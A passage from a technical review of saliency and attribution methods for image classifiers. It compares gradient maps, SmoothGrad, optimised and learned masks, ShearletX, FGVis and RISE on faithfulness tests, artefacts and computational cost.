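| Integrated Gradients | 60.3 | 80.9 |
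| SmoothGrad | 65.0 | 83.1 |
| Squared SmoothGrad | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad | 9.2 | 15.7 |

SmoothGrad's averaging made the gradient map less noisy but also less useful in a pixel-removal test. SmoothGrad did worse than the raw gradient and far worse than a random ranking. On Birdsnap, removing the 90% of pixels that it ranked highest lowered accuracy by less than 2 points, whereas removing as many pixels at random lowered it by more than 28.

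The sign of the derivatives explains part of this result. Hooker and colleagues ranked pixels by signed value, so the 10% that remained had the most negative values. Those pixels can be highly informative, because the score also depends on pixels with strong negative derivatives. When they squared the gradients before ranking, which ignores the sign, the raw gradient did slightly better than random. Gradient maps usually show absolute values, so the result for squared gradients is more relevant to them.

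Squared SmoothGrad and VarGrad did far better than single squared gradients, so squaring alone does not explain their success. Hooker and colleagues noticed that these two methods removed whole objects, while the others removed pixels scattered over the image. They did not establish why this happened or why it helped.

### Which classifier does retraining test?

Retraining solves the problem of unnatural images by replacing the classifier, and the new one may rely on other features. Hooker and colleagues acknowledged this limitation but argued that a large drop in accuracy still suggests that the removed pixels were informative to the original network.

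An experiment on an artificial dataset supported retraining. The dataset had 16 features, of which only four contained information about the class. The features were removed in the worst possible order, starting with the 12 uninformative ones. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, which made the worst ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy held steady until all 12 uninformative features, 75% of the total, were gone.

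There is another way to interpret this experiment. All 16 features contained a shared disturbance as well as a little noise of their own. A linear model can use uninformative features to estimate the disturbance and subtract it, so the original model may really have depended on them. A smaller example makes this clearer. Let s determine the class by its sign, let n be a disturbance, and let the three features be s + n, n − s and n. A classifier that subtracts the third feature from the first recovers s exactly:

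| | s = 1, n = 5 | s = −1, n = 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Features | 6, 4, 5 | 4, 6, 5 |
| Original classifier (first − third) | 1 | −1 |
| Original classifier, third feature set to 0 | 6 | 4 |
| Retrained classifier (first − second) | 2 | −2 |

Deleting the third feature makes the original classifier give the wrong sign in the second case. A retrained classifier can subtract the second feature instead and be just as accurate. The third feature would therefore appear unimportant after retraining, although the original classifier depends on it.

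ROAR measures how much information about the class disappears from the data, while deletion without retraining measures how one particular classifier responds. The second method is more relevant for explaining a classifier already in use, but the unnatural images it creates also affect its results.

### Retraining favours blurry maps

If masks or smoothed gradients did well after retraining, one would still have to rule out that the test simply rewards smooth shapes. Song, Cha and Seo (2023), in *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain*, found strong evidence that it does. They compared two kinds of random removal on CUB-200, a dataset of 200 bird species. One removed scattered pixels and the other removed a single rectangle of the same total area. Neither used the classifier. The retrained networks had these accuracies, in percent:

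| Share of the image removed | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random pixels | 75.6 | 72.7 | 71.0 | 67.7 | 62.0 |
| One random rectangle | 65.9 | 43.8 | 28.2 | 17.1 | 5.3 |

At 50%, the rectangle lowered accuracy by 43 points more. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are usually similar, so a network can still recognise a bird through scattered gaps, whereas a rectangle can remove the whole head. A map that highlights one connected region has the same advantage, whether or not it is the right region.

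Song and colleagues then blurred existing attribution maps slightly (with a standard deviation of one pixel) before ranking the pixels. This improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons across three datasets, nine kinds of map and three levels of removal. It also improved the result in 78 of 81 comparisons with ROAD, a later version of the test designed to reduce such biases. Many of the differences were small. Across the unblurred maps, a straight-line fit on the total variation of the removed regions accounted for 82–95% of the variation in accuracy, depending on the dataset and the share removed.

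Their theoretical argument uses the data processing inequality, which states that processing data cannot add information about its source. Blurring a map does not use the classifier, so the blurred map cannot contain more information about the classifier than the original did. They also constructed a case in which a map scores better on ROAR after losing information. An image has two pixels, each randomly black or white, and only the first determines the label. The map ranks the first pixel higher for one classifier and the second pixel higher for another. If both maps are replaced with one that always ranks the first pixel higher, removing the top pixel always removes the information that determines the label. This gives a perfect ROAR result, but the map no longer distinguishes between the two classifiers.

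The argument shows only that a better ROAR result after smoothing is not evidence that the map has become more faithful. It does not show that blurring makes maps less faithful. Averaging ten thermometer readings also adds no information, yet it gives a better estimate of the temperature than a single reading. A blurred map may similarly be a better guide to which region matters.

A mask can also score poorly because it is accurate. If it replaces exactly the pixels of a bird with grey, the retrained network can learn to recognise the bird from the outline of the grey area. Song and colleagues cite earlier work that identified this leak of information through the mask's shape and led to ROAD.

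Neither they nor Hooker and colleagues tested optimised masks. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) compared several attribution methods, including extremal perturbations, and used retraining as one of its tests.

InputIBA, Zhang and colleagues' own method, shows that a finely detailed map can do well in tests of faithfulness. It optimises a mask at the full resolution of the image and replaces what the mask removes with noise. The method first identifies the features in a middle layer that the prediction depends on, then searches for an input mask that reproduces them. It refines this mask to let through as little information as possible while keeping the prediction. The guidance from the middle layer may partly replace the smoothness constraint used in other methods. Zhang and colleagues compared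 three fine-grained methods, including Integrated Gradients, and only InputIBA consistently highlighted features that their tests rated as important, though they were evaluating their own method.

### What people conclude from a clean map

Hooker and colleagues remark that people often prefer averaged gradient maps because they look less noisy. But the signed SmoothGrad maps in their experiments did worse than a random ranking, so this preference does not reliably predict how a map will do in a retraining test.

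A map's appearance can mislead. Adebayo and colleagues multiplied a photograph by the output of an edge detector, which does not depend on any classifier, and the result looked strikingly similar to several attribution maps. Someone who knows that the photograph shows a bird will see the bird's outline and may take it as confirmation that the classifier used it. Adebayo and colleagues also thought an analyst could plausibly accept an Integrated Gradients map from a network trained on random labels as a legitimate explanation.

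These observations concern what people might conclude, but neither paper measured how well users understood a classifier. A controlled experiment would give some participants masks, some gradient maps and some no map, then ask them to predict how the classifier will respond to an edited image. It would also need to measure their trust in the classifier separately from the accuracy of their predictions. If masks raised trust but not accuracy, their cleaner appearance would make people more confident in the classifier without helping them notice its mistakes.

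## What do smooth masks miss or distort?

The constraints that make a mask smooth also limit the shapes it can take, so it can miss evidence that is small, thin or finely patterned. Other errors come from the fill that replaces hidden pixels, or from reporting only one mask when several would work, and these would affect even an unconstrained mask.

### Small and thin evidence

Fong and Vedaldi's mask search did poorly on very small objects. They attributed this to the sparsity and total-variation penalties, which suit objects that are easy to see.

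Their default settings suggest how this happens. Because the method blurs the enlarged mask, deleting a single cell of 8 by 8 pixels reaches only about a third of full strength at the cell's centre. Deleting a small object almost completely takes a block of about 3 by 3 cells, whose border adds 0.12 to the objective if its edges are sharp. If larger objects dominate the photograph, the probability of the small object's class may start at only 0.05, so deleting the object can lower it by at most 0.05. Leaving the image alone then gives a lower objective than deleting the object. Softer edges would add less to the objective, but they would spread the deletion over the surroundings.

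Thin shapes are at a further disadvantage because they have long borders. A block of 4 by 6 cells has 20 jumps around it, which add a penalty of 0.20. A line of 24 cells has the same area but 50 jumps, which add a penalty of 0.50.

Extremal perturbations have no such penalty, but their masks have a minimum width. With the kernel in Facebook's code, a mask cell set to 1 fully keeps everything within about 10 pixels and keeps at least half of everything within about 23 pixels. A mask that fully keeps a blood vessel 3 pixels wide therefore also keeps a strip of background on each side about three times the vessel's width.

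In *SSplain*, Sunger, Imbiriba and colleagues (2025) designed masks for this kind of evidence. Their classifier detects retinopathy of prematurity, an eye disease of premature infants, in images that show only the retina's blood vessels on a black background. Doctors judge the disease's severity by how wide and twisted the vessels are.

SSplain minimises the classification loss of the masked image plus a total-variation penalty. It allows non-zero mask values only on vessels, and on at most half of the vessel pixels. The search alternates between a gradient step, which improves the loss and the smoothness, and a correction step, which keeps the largest mask values, sets the rest to zero and clips everything to the range from 0 to 1. Thin shapes can survive because the total-variation penalty has a weight of only 0.00001. A straight vessel 500 pixels long, with about 1,000 jumps along its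 sides, adds just 0.01 to the objective.

SSplain did better than nine other methods, including extremal perturbations and several kinds of gradient map, in insertion and deletion tests on 100 images. Its highlighted pixels also formed longer connected stretches of vessel. Extremal perturbations picked out disconnected regions and did not follow the vessels. Multiplying the gradient by the image highlighted areas similar to SSplain's, but in fragments.

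Part of this advantage comes from the restriction to vessels. Most of the other methods gave some importance to the black background, so empty pixels took up places in their rankings. Sunger and colleagues allowed for this in some comparisons by matching the amount of vessel revealed, and SSplain still highlighted wide and twisted vessels more strongly. This shows that its maps agree with what doctors look for, but it is weaker evidence about what the classifier uses. The longer connected stretches also come partly from the smoothness penalty. On Fashion-MNIST, two of the other methods did better than SSplain in the deletion test but much worse in the insertion test.

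SSplain's smoothness suits vessels because its designers knew the shape of the evidence in advance, whereas a general-purpose mask is designed without that knowledge. A gradient map doesn't require it because each pixel has a separate value, which may help to explain why raw gradients did fairly well on the retinal photographs discussed earlier. However, a real response a few pixels wide can look just like noise in a gradient map.

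### Masking patterns instead of pixels

A smooth mask also separates overlapping patterns poorly. If a child is playing a harp, a smooth mask that keeps the harp will also keep much of the child, so it cannot show whether the classifier needs both. ShearletX, which Kolek and colleagues developed to avoid false edges without smoothing the mask, addresses this by representing the image differently.

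A shearlet is a small, elongated wave pattern with a particular position, size and direction. The shearlet transform writes an image as a sum of such patterns and gives each one a coefficient, which states how strongly the pattern is present. ShearletX applies the mask to these coefficients. A simpler decomposition of four pixels shows why this helps:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
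| Image | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Average brightness | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Coarse shading | 0.15 | 0.15 | −0.15 | −0.15 |
| Fine stripes | 0.1 | −0.1 | 0.1 | −0.1 |

The components in the last three rows add up to the image. A pixel mask must keep or delete the shading and the stripes together, because they occupy the same pixels. A mask over the three components can keep the stripes and remove the shading.

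ShearletX looks for the mask m that maximises

E_u[ f_c(T⁻¹(m·T(x) + (1 − m)·u)) ] − λ₁‖m‖₁ − λ₂‖T⁻¹(m·T(x))‖₁.

Here T is the shearlet transform, T⁻¹ turns coefficients back into an image, and f_c is the class probability. The fill u is random noise whose mean and spread match the image's coefficients at each size and direction. E_u is the average over this noise, estimated from 16 samples. The first penalty limits how many coefficients the mask keeps. The second limits the total brightness of the image that remains, which removes blurry patches that the classifier does not need. Neither penalty requires neighbouring mask values to be similar.

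Pixel masks can easily create new edges. A mask that keeps half of an evenly grey sky and turns the other half black creates a sharp line that was not in the photograph. In the shearlet transform, the fine-scale coefficients of an even area are close to zero, and multiplying them by a number between 0 and 1 cannot make them larger. Kolek and colleagues used this to prove that masking shearlets creates no new edges in an idealised image with unlimited resolution. Real images have a limited number of pixels, so the proof applies to them only approximately.

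On the same 500 ImageNet photographs, ShearletX had a somewhat higher hallucination score than the smooth masks of extremal perturbations, but its worst scores were far below those of unconstrained pixel masks. Kolek and colleagues also measured how efficient each mask was, by dividing the share of the class probability it retained by the share of the image's information it retained. A mask that keeps 90% of the probability and 30% of the information scores 3. ShearletX scored significantly higher than smooth masks with each of three measures of information, whether the smooth masks covered 5%, 10% or 20% of the image.

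This comparison favours ShearletX because its objective rewards a high class probability and penalises total brightness, which is one of the three measures of information. Extremal perturbations instead have to fill a fixed area. The score also doesn't detect artefacts, since unconstrained pixel masks scored highest with one of the measures. ShearletX's ability to separate the harp from the child is more convincing evidence. The classifier still recognised the harp without the player, which a smooth mask could not have shown.

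Gradient maps have enough resolution to show a harp string, but like smooth masks, they give each pixel a single value, so they don't separate overlapping patterns. In a photograph of a throne, Guided Backpropagation highlighted many unrelated edges, including those of the floor tiles.

### Preventing artefacts without smoothing

Wagner, Köhler and colleagues (2019), in *Interpretable and Fine-Grained Visual Explanations for Convolutional Neural Networks*, kept the mask in pixel space and dropped the smoothness constraints. Their method, FGVis, has a separate mask value for each colour of each pixel. It prevents artefacts by controlling which features the edited image can activate inside the network.

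The rule is that a unit may respond to the edited image only if it also responded to the original, and no more strongly. FGVis enforces the rule on the backward pass. Wherever a unit breaks it, the method sets the derivative passing through that unit to zero, so the search gains nothing from activating it further. For a ReLU, this works as follows:

| Response to the original image | Response to the edited image | Derivative |
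|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 1.5 | Passes |
| 2.0 | 2.4 | Blocked |
| 0 | 0.3 | Blocked |

To test the filter, Wagner and colleagues searched for masks that supported the class to which the network gave the lowest probability. They used 1,000 ImageNet photographs, started from a blank image and did not penalise mask size. Without the filter, the search succeeded for every photograph on all four networks tested. In one case, it turned a photograph of a lizard into an image that the network classified as a limousine with probability 1. With the filter, it succeeded for 0.2% of the photographs on VGG16 and for none on AlexNet, ResNet50 and GoogLeNet.

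This is strong evidence that smoothness is only one of several ways to prevent artefacts. This test resembles the soundness test of Gupta and colleagues, in which smoother masks were less likely to justify a wrong label, but here the masks have full resolution. It would be harder with a wrong label to which the network assigns a relatively high probability, because the original image already activates some of that label's features.

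Guided Backpropagation also alters derivatives on the backward pass, and its maps barely depend on the trained weights. FGVis, however, uses the altered derivatives only to search for an edited image, which anyone can run through the unaltered network.

The finer masks revealed details that a smooth mask would have missed. For the class "fence", the mask consisted mainly of the fence's own pixels. On 89 retinal photographs, FGVis detected several kinds of damage about as well as methods trained specifically for this task. Wagner and colleagues thought its advantage was clearest for small red dots that cover only a few pixels. However, for these results they required only 25% overlap with the regions experts had marked, whereas a similar earlier method had required 50%.

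With a separate mask value for each colour, Wagner and colleagues also found that masks for school buses kept the yellow, while those for minivans kept mostly edges. They checked this without masks by swapping the colour channels of photographs that the network had classified correctly. Only 8.3% of the school buses kept their label, compared with 83.3% of the minivans. There were 42 buses and 21 minivans, so the samples were small, but the difference is large. A mask with one value per pixel can show where the bus is but not that its colour matters.

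Masks that recover fine detail also bring back some of the texture of gradient maps. FGVis masks for ResNet50 had a grid pattern, which was also faintly visible outside the object. Wagner and colleagues left the cause to future research, but one plausible cause is the alternating derivatives that striding produces.

FGVis does not smooth its masks, so differences in smoothness between networks are more informative than with other mask methods. *HyenaPixel* (2024), a paper on image classifiers with very large convolutions, applied FGVis to several architectures. The masks looked smoother and denser for transformer-based networks than for classical convolutional networks. Some of the smoothness therefore seems to come from the classifier, although the comparison was by eye and the gradient filter may affect the architectures differently.

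### Fills that leave evidence or add something new

The fill used in a deletion mask can leave in place some of the evidence the mask is meant to remove. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen (2019) tested this on 1,000 photographs of birds. They replaced each bird with one of four fills and recorded how often a classifier still named the right species. One fill came from an inpainter, a neural network that fills a gap with content that fits its surroundings.

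| Fill | Still classified correctly |
|---|---|
| None (original photograph) | 92.3% |
| Blur | 26.4% |
| Grey | 13.3% |
| Inpainted content | 8.9% |
| Random noise | 4.4% |

A blurred bird keeps its outline and much of its colour, which was enough for the classifier to recognise it in about a quarter of the photographs. In a separate set of 2,000 images, blurring the whole image still left an average class probability of 0.32. When blur cannot remove the evidence, the deletion game may have no good small mask, and Agarwal and Nguyen found masks that covered the entire image.

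The background can be a clue to the species, so the correct figure in the table is probably not zero, and the lowest is not necessarily the best. Noise may have lowered the accuracy partly by making the image look strange to the network.

Unnatural fills can also change the class score when they hide no relevant evidence. Agarwal and Nguyen slid a 53-by-53-pixel patch over 1,000 ImageNet photographs. When the patch lay outside the box around the object, a grey patch changed the class probability by 0.09 on average, and an inpainted one by 0.04. In one photograph, greying out parts of the background lowered the probability of "freight car" from 0.832 to 0.003, although the car was still visible. A mask method that used this fill could mark the background as essential.

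Inpainting makes the edited images more realistic, but it can also restore the evidence that the mask deleted. If a mask deletes half of a freight car, the inpainter may complete the car, and the deleted half will seem unimportant. Kolek and colleagues avoided inpainted fills for this reason. An explanation made with inpainting depends on both the classifier and the inpainter.

This problem affects the two games differently. In *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, Chang and colleagues (2019) combined inpainting with the preservation game in a method called FIDO-CA. The inpainter then has to generate a whole background around an isolated object, which it was not trained to do. When Agarwal and Nguyen tried this on images of birds, the inpainter added feathers and beaks to the background. In the deletion game, the inpainter only has to continue the background across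 the gap left by the object.

Agarwal and Nguyen therefore used the deletion game, but they also redesigned the search. They removed the sparsity penalty, the total-variation penalty and the jitter. Their search starts with nothing deleted, deletes the two mask cells with the largest gradients at each step, and stops when the class probability reaches the level of chance. The mask still has only 28 by 28 cells. They tested this search with both blurred and inpainted fills:

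| Method | Wrong boxes in the localisation test | Deletion test (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Fong and Vedaldi's search, blur | 29.35% | 0.165 |
| Redesigned search, blur | 24.40% | 0.153 |
| Redesigned search, inpainting | 24.03% | 0.131 |
| FIDO-CA | 27.90% | 0.164 |

Most of the improvement in localisation came from the redesign, since inpainting reduced the error by only another 0.37 points. In the deletion test, inpainting contributed more than the redesign. Inpainting therefore seems to help, but the localisation result alone would be weak evidence for that.

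A raw gradient map needs no fill, so it avoids these errors, but it shows only how the classifier's output responds to tiny changes in the image. Gradient methods that try to account for the effect of removing image content entirely also need a reference image, such as the baseline in Integrated Gradients.

### One mask among many

A search returns a single mask even when different masks would do equally well. Take the earlier example of a photograph with two dogs. Suppose the probability of "dog" is 0.95 when both are visible, 0.90 when only one is, and 0.05 when neither is. Let the sparsity penalty be 0.10 for each dog deleted in the deletion game or kept in the preservation game, and ignore the smoothness penalty. Both games minimise their totals:

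| | No dog | One dog | Both dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion game, dogs deleted | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Preservation game, dogs kept | −0.05 | −0.80 | −0.75 |

When an image contains two dogs, the deletion game marks both and the preservation game marks only one. The preservation objective does not determine which one, so the result depends on the starting mask or a small difference in the derivatives. Someone who sees the mask could wrongly conclude that the classifier ignored the other dog.

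The deletion game can also mark only one dog if the method fixes the mask's area. Suppose each dog fills 10% of the image and the mask may delete only 10%. Deleting one dog lowers the probability to 0.90, while deleting half of each leaves both recognisable and the probability at 0.95. The best mask then covers one dog, and again it could be either. If the mask may delete 20%, the best mask covers both dogs.

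If the classifier needs two regions together, such as a bicycle's frame and its wheels, the pattern reverses. Deleting either region lowers the score, while preserving the score requires both. Wagner and colleagues observed that deletion masks generally highlight fewer pixels than preservation masks, which suggests that this pattern is common in photographs. The parts of an object that a deletion mask does not highlight may therefore still be relevant.

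Playing both games and repeating each search from several starting masks would reveal many of these alternatives. Trying a range of mask areas, as extremal perturbations do, also helps if the user looks beyond the smallest sufficient mask, because the second dog appears once the mask is large enough.

A gradient map treats two identical dogs the same way, unless their positions affect the network differently. But if either dog alone is enough for the classification, the derivatives for both may be close to zero, as in the earlier example with two white pixels. Even when both dogs are visible in the map, it does not show whether the classifier needs both or only one.

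### Seeds, starting masks and other settings

Bansal, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *SAM*, measured how much the masks from Fong and Vedaldi's method depend on the user's choices. Using 1,735 ImageNet photographs, they varied the number of steps, the width of the blur and the random seed that determines the starting mask. They compared standard versions of ResNet-50 and GoogLeNet with adversarially trained versions.

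All three settings changed the masks. As the blur widened, the masks became noisier and more scattered for the standard ResNet-50, but smoother and more compact for the adversarially trained version. The search also converged within about 10 steps for the adversarially trained networks, while the masks for the standard networks varied a lot with the number of steps. The same constraints on the mask can therefore give stable results for one classifier and unstable results for another.

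Starting the search from a central disc, as Fong and Vedaldi do, avoids the random seed but strongly biases the search towards one type of explanation, according to Bansal and colleagues. A random start removes this bias, but two runs on the same image can then produce different masks.

Average benchmark scores hide much of this variation. Changing the number of steps moved the average insertion score 74 times as much as changing the seed did, and changing the blur moved it 16.6 times as much. The average over many photographs hardly depends on the seed because differences between individual masks cancel out, but a doctor looking at the mask for one patient's scan does not benefit from that averaging.

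The mask also depends on the penalty weights. In the example with two dogs, lowering the penalty from 0.10 to 0.04 per dog, with the same classifier and photograph, changes the preservation game's totals to −0.86 for one dog and −0.87 for both, so the mask now includes both.

A raw gradient map has no such settings, but it can change a lot when the image changes slightly. Bansal and colleagues added random noise to each photograph and compared the gradient maps before and after. The rank correlation between the two maps was about 36 times as high for the adversarially trained networks as for the standard networks.

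SmoothGrad reduces this instability but adds its own settings. Increasing the number of noisy copies makes the result more repeatable, but changing the noise level can change which pixels look important.

Smoothing can also hide differences between classifiers. As Bansal and colleagues increased the number of noisy copies, the SmoothGrad maps of the standard ResNet-50 became up to 1.4 times as similar to the raw gradient maps of the adversarially trained one. They warned that this could mislead users, because the networks differ. Some of the added similarity may be real, since both networks classified all the photographs correctly and may rely on the same broad regions. But users cannot tell from the smoothed map alone how sensitive the standard network is to fine changes in the pixels.

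Someone who alters an image to fool a classifier can make its gradient map or optimised mask misleading at the same time, as *Interpretable Deep Learning under Fire* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) showed.

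## What does each kind of map cost to compute?

Most of the computation for an attribution map is running the classifier, so we can compare methods by counting passes through the network. A forward pass computes the class scores, and a backward pass computes the derivatives. The two take roughly the same amount of arithmetic if we need derivatives only with respect to the image, not the weights.

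### Passes for one image and one class

| Method | Forward passes | Backward passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient map | 1 | 1 |
| SmoothGrad, 50 noisy copies | 50 | 50 |
| Fong and Vedaldi's mask, 300 steps | 300 | 300 |
| Extremal perturbations, one area | 1,600 | 1,600 |
| Extremal perturbations, six areas | 9,600 | 9,600 |

Fong and Vedaldi's method also needs up to about 35 forward passes to choose its starting disc. Running extremal perturbations for 800 steps, the default in Facebook's code, would halve the figures for that method.

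If a forward and a backward pass together take 0.02 seconds, a gradient map takes 0.02 seconds, SmoothGrad takes 1 second, Fong and Vedaldi's mask takes 6 seconds, and six extremal perturbations take more than 3 minutes. Each method needs the same number of passes for a large vision transformer, but each pass takes longer.

A graphics processor can shorten some of these times by handling several images at once. It can process SmoothGrad's noisy copies together because they don't depend on each other. The steps of a mask search must run in sequence, because each step starts from the mask the previous step produced. Separate searches, such as those for different areas or different images, can run at the same time.

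A gradient map for a second class takes little extra compute, because the forward pass has already computed every class score and only the backward pass has to be repeated. Making a mask for a second class requires a new search.

### Measured times

Muzellec and colleagues timed several methods on 100 ImageNet photographs, using a ResNet50 and an Nvidia T4 graphics processor. Raw gradient maps took 0.78 seconds in total, and SmoothGrad took 46.6 seconds, about 60 times as long. Filtering the gradients with FORGrad added less than 2 seconds to either method. RISE, which uses thousands of random masks, took 626 seconds.

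Small differences in such timings can come from the software more than the method. Guided Backpropagation needs the same number of passes as the raw gradient but took 8.25 seconds. Grad-CAM took 5.24 seconds, although it back-propagates through only the last part of the network.

Stalder, Perraudin and colleagues included optimised masks in their timings, which appear in the supplement to *What You See is What You Classify* (2022). They ran every method on the same Tesla P100 processor and computed maps for all the classes present in each photograph. Dividing their totals for ResNet-50 by the number of photographs gives these times in seconds:

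| Method | VOC07, 210 photographs | COCO, 1,000 photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.05 | 0.09 |
| Learned masker | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| RISE | 13 | 13 |
| iGOS++ | 33 | 69 |
| Extremal perturbations | 82 | 96 |

The learned masker is a second network that outputs masks directly. Its times exclude training, which took up to 12 hours for VOC07 and up to two days for COCO. If training takes two days, the masker saves time overall compared with extremal perturbations after about 1,800 COCO photographs and compared with RISE after about 13,000, but it would hardly ever save time compared with Grad-CAM.

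RISE took the same time per photograph on both datasets, while iGOS++ took twice as long on COCO. This is probably because COCO photographs tend to contain more classes, and iGOS++ has to search again for each one. RISE can reuse its forward passes because each one returns the scores for every class.

### RISE: maps without derivatives

Gradient maps and optimised masks both require the network's derivatives. Someone who can only send images to a classifier over the internet and get scores back cannot back-propagate through it. They could estimate each derivative by changing one number in the image and running the classifier again, but a single gradient map would then take more than 150,000 forward passes. Estimating the derivatives for the 784 cells of Fong and Vedaldi's mask would take about 235,000 passes over 300 steps.

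Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) proposed *RISE*, which needs only the classifier's scores. It draws a random grid of 7 by 7 cells, each with an equal chance of being 0 or 1. It enlarges the grid to 256 by 256 pixels by interpolating between the cells, and cuts out a mask of 224 by 224 pixels at a random position. Multiplying the image by this mask darkens the hidden parts to black, and the classifier scores the result. Petsiuk and colleagues repeated this 4,000 times for VGG16 and 8,000 times for ResNet50.

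The value of the map at pixel v is

R(v) = (1 / (N·p)) Σᵢ f(Mᵢ·x)·Mᵢ(v), for i = 1, …, N.

Here N is the number of masks, p is the average mask value, 0.5, Mᵢ is the i-th mask and f is the class probability. Covert and colleagues point out that if the masks contained only zeros and ones, this would estimate the average class probability over all masks that show the pixel.

A small example shows how this works and how it can go wrong. An image has three regions, and the score is 0.9 if region A is visible and 0.1 otherwise. The table shows the maps from two possible draws of four masks:

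| Visible regions in the four masks | Value for A | Value for B | Value for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B; A and C; B; C | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| A and B; A and B; C; C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.1 |

In the first draw, A correctly stands out. In the second, B looks as important as A because the two happened to always appear together. More masks make such coincidences rarer, but halving the random error takes about four times as many passes.

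RISE maps are smooth because each is a weighted sum of masks that take more than 30 pixels to change from 0 to 1. Even random scores would produce a map of soft blobs. Petsiuk and colleagues chose coarse masks because masking pixels independently can trigger adversarial effects and would require far more samples for a good estimate.

RISE's maps are free of grain, but Petsiuk and colleagues published examples in which the background stays highlighted. They attributed this partly to using only a sample of the possible masks, and found it especially with objects of varying sizes. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025), a review of explanation methods for object detectors, nonetheless describes the maps as "smooth, noise-free".

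In the RISE paper's insertion and deletion tests on ImageNet, RISE did better than Grad-CAM for both networks. On insertion with ResNet50, RISE scored 0.727 and Grad-CAM scored 0.677. The deletion test resembles the way RISE makes its maps, since both replace parts of the image with a constant colour, but the insertion test used a blurred background.

RISE also had the highest faithfulness (insertion minus deletion) of the methods Muzellec and colleagues tested on ResNet50, at 0.41. SmoothGrad with their filter reached 0.37 in about a thirteenth of the time. RISE scored lowest on their other measure, μFidelity. Its extra computation is therefore easiest to justify when derivatives are unavailable.

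### Training a network to output masks

A mask search has to be run again for every image. Dabkowski and Gal (2017), in *Real Time Image Saliency for Black Box Classifiers*, instead trained a second network, the masker, to output a good mask in a single forward pass. This method requires the classifier's derivatives only during training. The trained masker processed more than 100 images per second on a standard graphics processor.

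Their training objective combines the preservation and deletion games. For an image x and a class c, the masker minimises

λ₁·TV(M) + λ₂·AV(M) − log f_c(Φ(x, M)) + λ₃·f_c(Φ(x, 1 − M))^λ₄.

TV is the total-variation penalty with squared differences, and AV is the average mask value. The third term corresponds to the preservation game and the fourth to the deletion game. The exponent λ₄ is set to 0.3, so lowering an already small probability still reduces the fourth term noticeably. For example, lowering the probability p from 0.01 to 0.001 reduces p^0.3 from 0.25 to 0.13, while p itself falls by only 0.009.

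The masker starts with a frozen ResNet-50 trained to recognise ImageNet classes. It compares the features at each position of the network's coarsest layer with a learned description of the requested class and suppresses positions that do not match. Further layers add detail from the ResNet's finer layers, producing a mask at a quarter of the image's resolution. During training, the fill is a blurred copy of the image half the time and a random colour with noise otherwise, so the masker cannot adapt to one fill.

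At first, the masker always selected the dominant object, whichever class was requested. Dabkowski and Gal fixed this by requesting a wrong class 30% of the time and, in those cases, penalising only the size of the mask. This trains the masker to produce an empty mask when the requested class is absent.

They trained separate maskers for three classifiers, each on 250,000 ImageNet images. They thought that a mask optimised for a single image overfits to it and needs strong smoothing to prevent artefacts, whereas a masker has difficulty learning artefacts that work across many images. Training a masker therefore constrains the masks further, although the objective still penalises total variation. In the localisation test, the masker for GoogLeNet drew 36.9% of the boxes incorrectly. Fong and Vedaldi had reported 43.1% for optimised masks and 41.7% for raw gradients.

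### Which ingredients matter

Phang, Park and Geras (2020), in *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Map Methods for Model Interpretability*, tested the parts of such maskers separately. Their masker has only two convolutional layers and receives activations from inside a ResNet-50 classifier, but no class label. They tried to select a region that preserves the correct class and leaves the classifier as uncertain as possible about the rest of the image.

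These are the percentages of incorrect boxes on 50,000 ImageNet images that they set aside for comparing designs:

| Training setup | Fixed classifier | Continually retrained classifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Preserve the class in the selected region | 39.8 | 40.3 |
| Make predictions for the rest uncertain | 39.7 | 34.3 |
| Both | 35.7 | 33.4 |
| Both, using only the last two blocks of activations | 36.1 | 33.2 |

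Combining the two aims improved the results in both columns. The early layers added almost nothing, even though they have the highest resolution. Filling the removed areas with generated content did not improve localisation either.

Continually retraining the classifier on masked images reduced the error further, but it also changes what the masks explain. As Phang and colleagues acknowledge, a masker trained against many versions of a classifier finds regions that any such classifier might use, so it may be a poor guide to one particular classifier. They selected designs by how well the masks located objects, which favours this kind of masker whether or not it explains the classifier in use.

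Their masker needed surprisingly little data. When it was trained on ten images from each of the 1,000 classes, its error was only 0.7 points higher than with the whole training set for the same number of steps, and 2.7 points higher than after full training. Ten images from each of 1,000 classes also worked better than 125 from each of 100, so variety mattered more than quantity. Training still took as many steps as one pass through all of ImageNet, so the saving was mainly in data. These results also come from the version with retrained classifiers.

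### Masks for every class at once

Stalder and colleagues trained a masker that outputs one mask per class in a single pass, or 20 masks for each VOC07 photograph. During training, the classifier stays frozen and the masker combines the masks of all classes present in the photograph by taking the largest value at each pixel. The objective rewards correct classification of the part this combined mask keeps and uncertain predictions for the rest. It also penalises large masks for absent classes, and it keeps each present class's mask between a minimum and a maximum area with a sorting method based on the one in extremal perturbations.

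Their total-variation penalty uses absolute differences, which don't favour gradual edges. This helps explain why their masks have crisper outlines than the soft ones of Fong and Vedaldi.

To check whether the masks were specific to a class, they took photographs containing cats and kept only the region that a method had marked for "cat" or for "dog". VGG-16 gave "cat" an average probability of 72.8% on the full photographs. The masked versions gave these percentages:

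| Method | Region marked for "cat" | Region marked for "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Stalder and colleagues | 60.6 | 6.3 |
| Grad-CAM | 43.7 | 9.0 |
| RISE | 49.6 | 41.9 |
| Dabkowski and Gal's objective | 72.6 | 59.2 |

A good method should have a high value in the first column and a low one in the second. RISE often left enough of the cat visible even when its map was for "dog". But the comparison doesn't control for region size, so a mask that keeps most of the photograph will score high in both columns. Stalder and colleagues also trained their masker for much the same task. For the last row, they used Dabkowski and Gal's objective with their own network, so the result may not apply to the original masker.

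### Does a learned mask explain the classifier?

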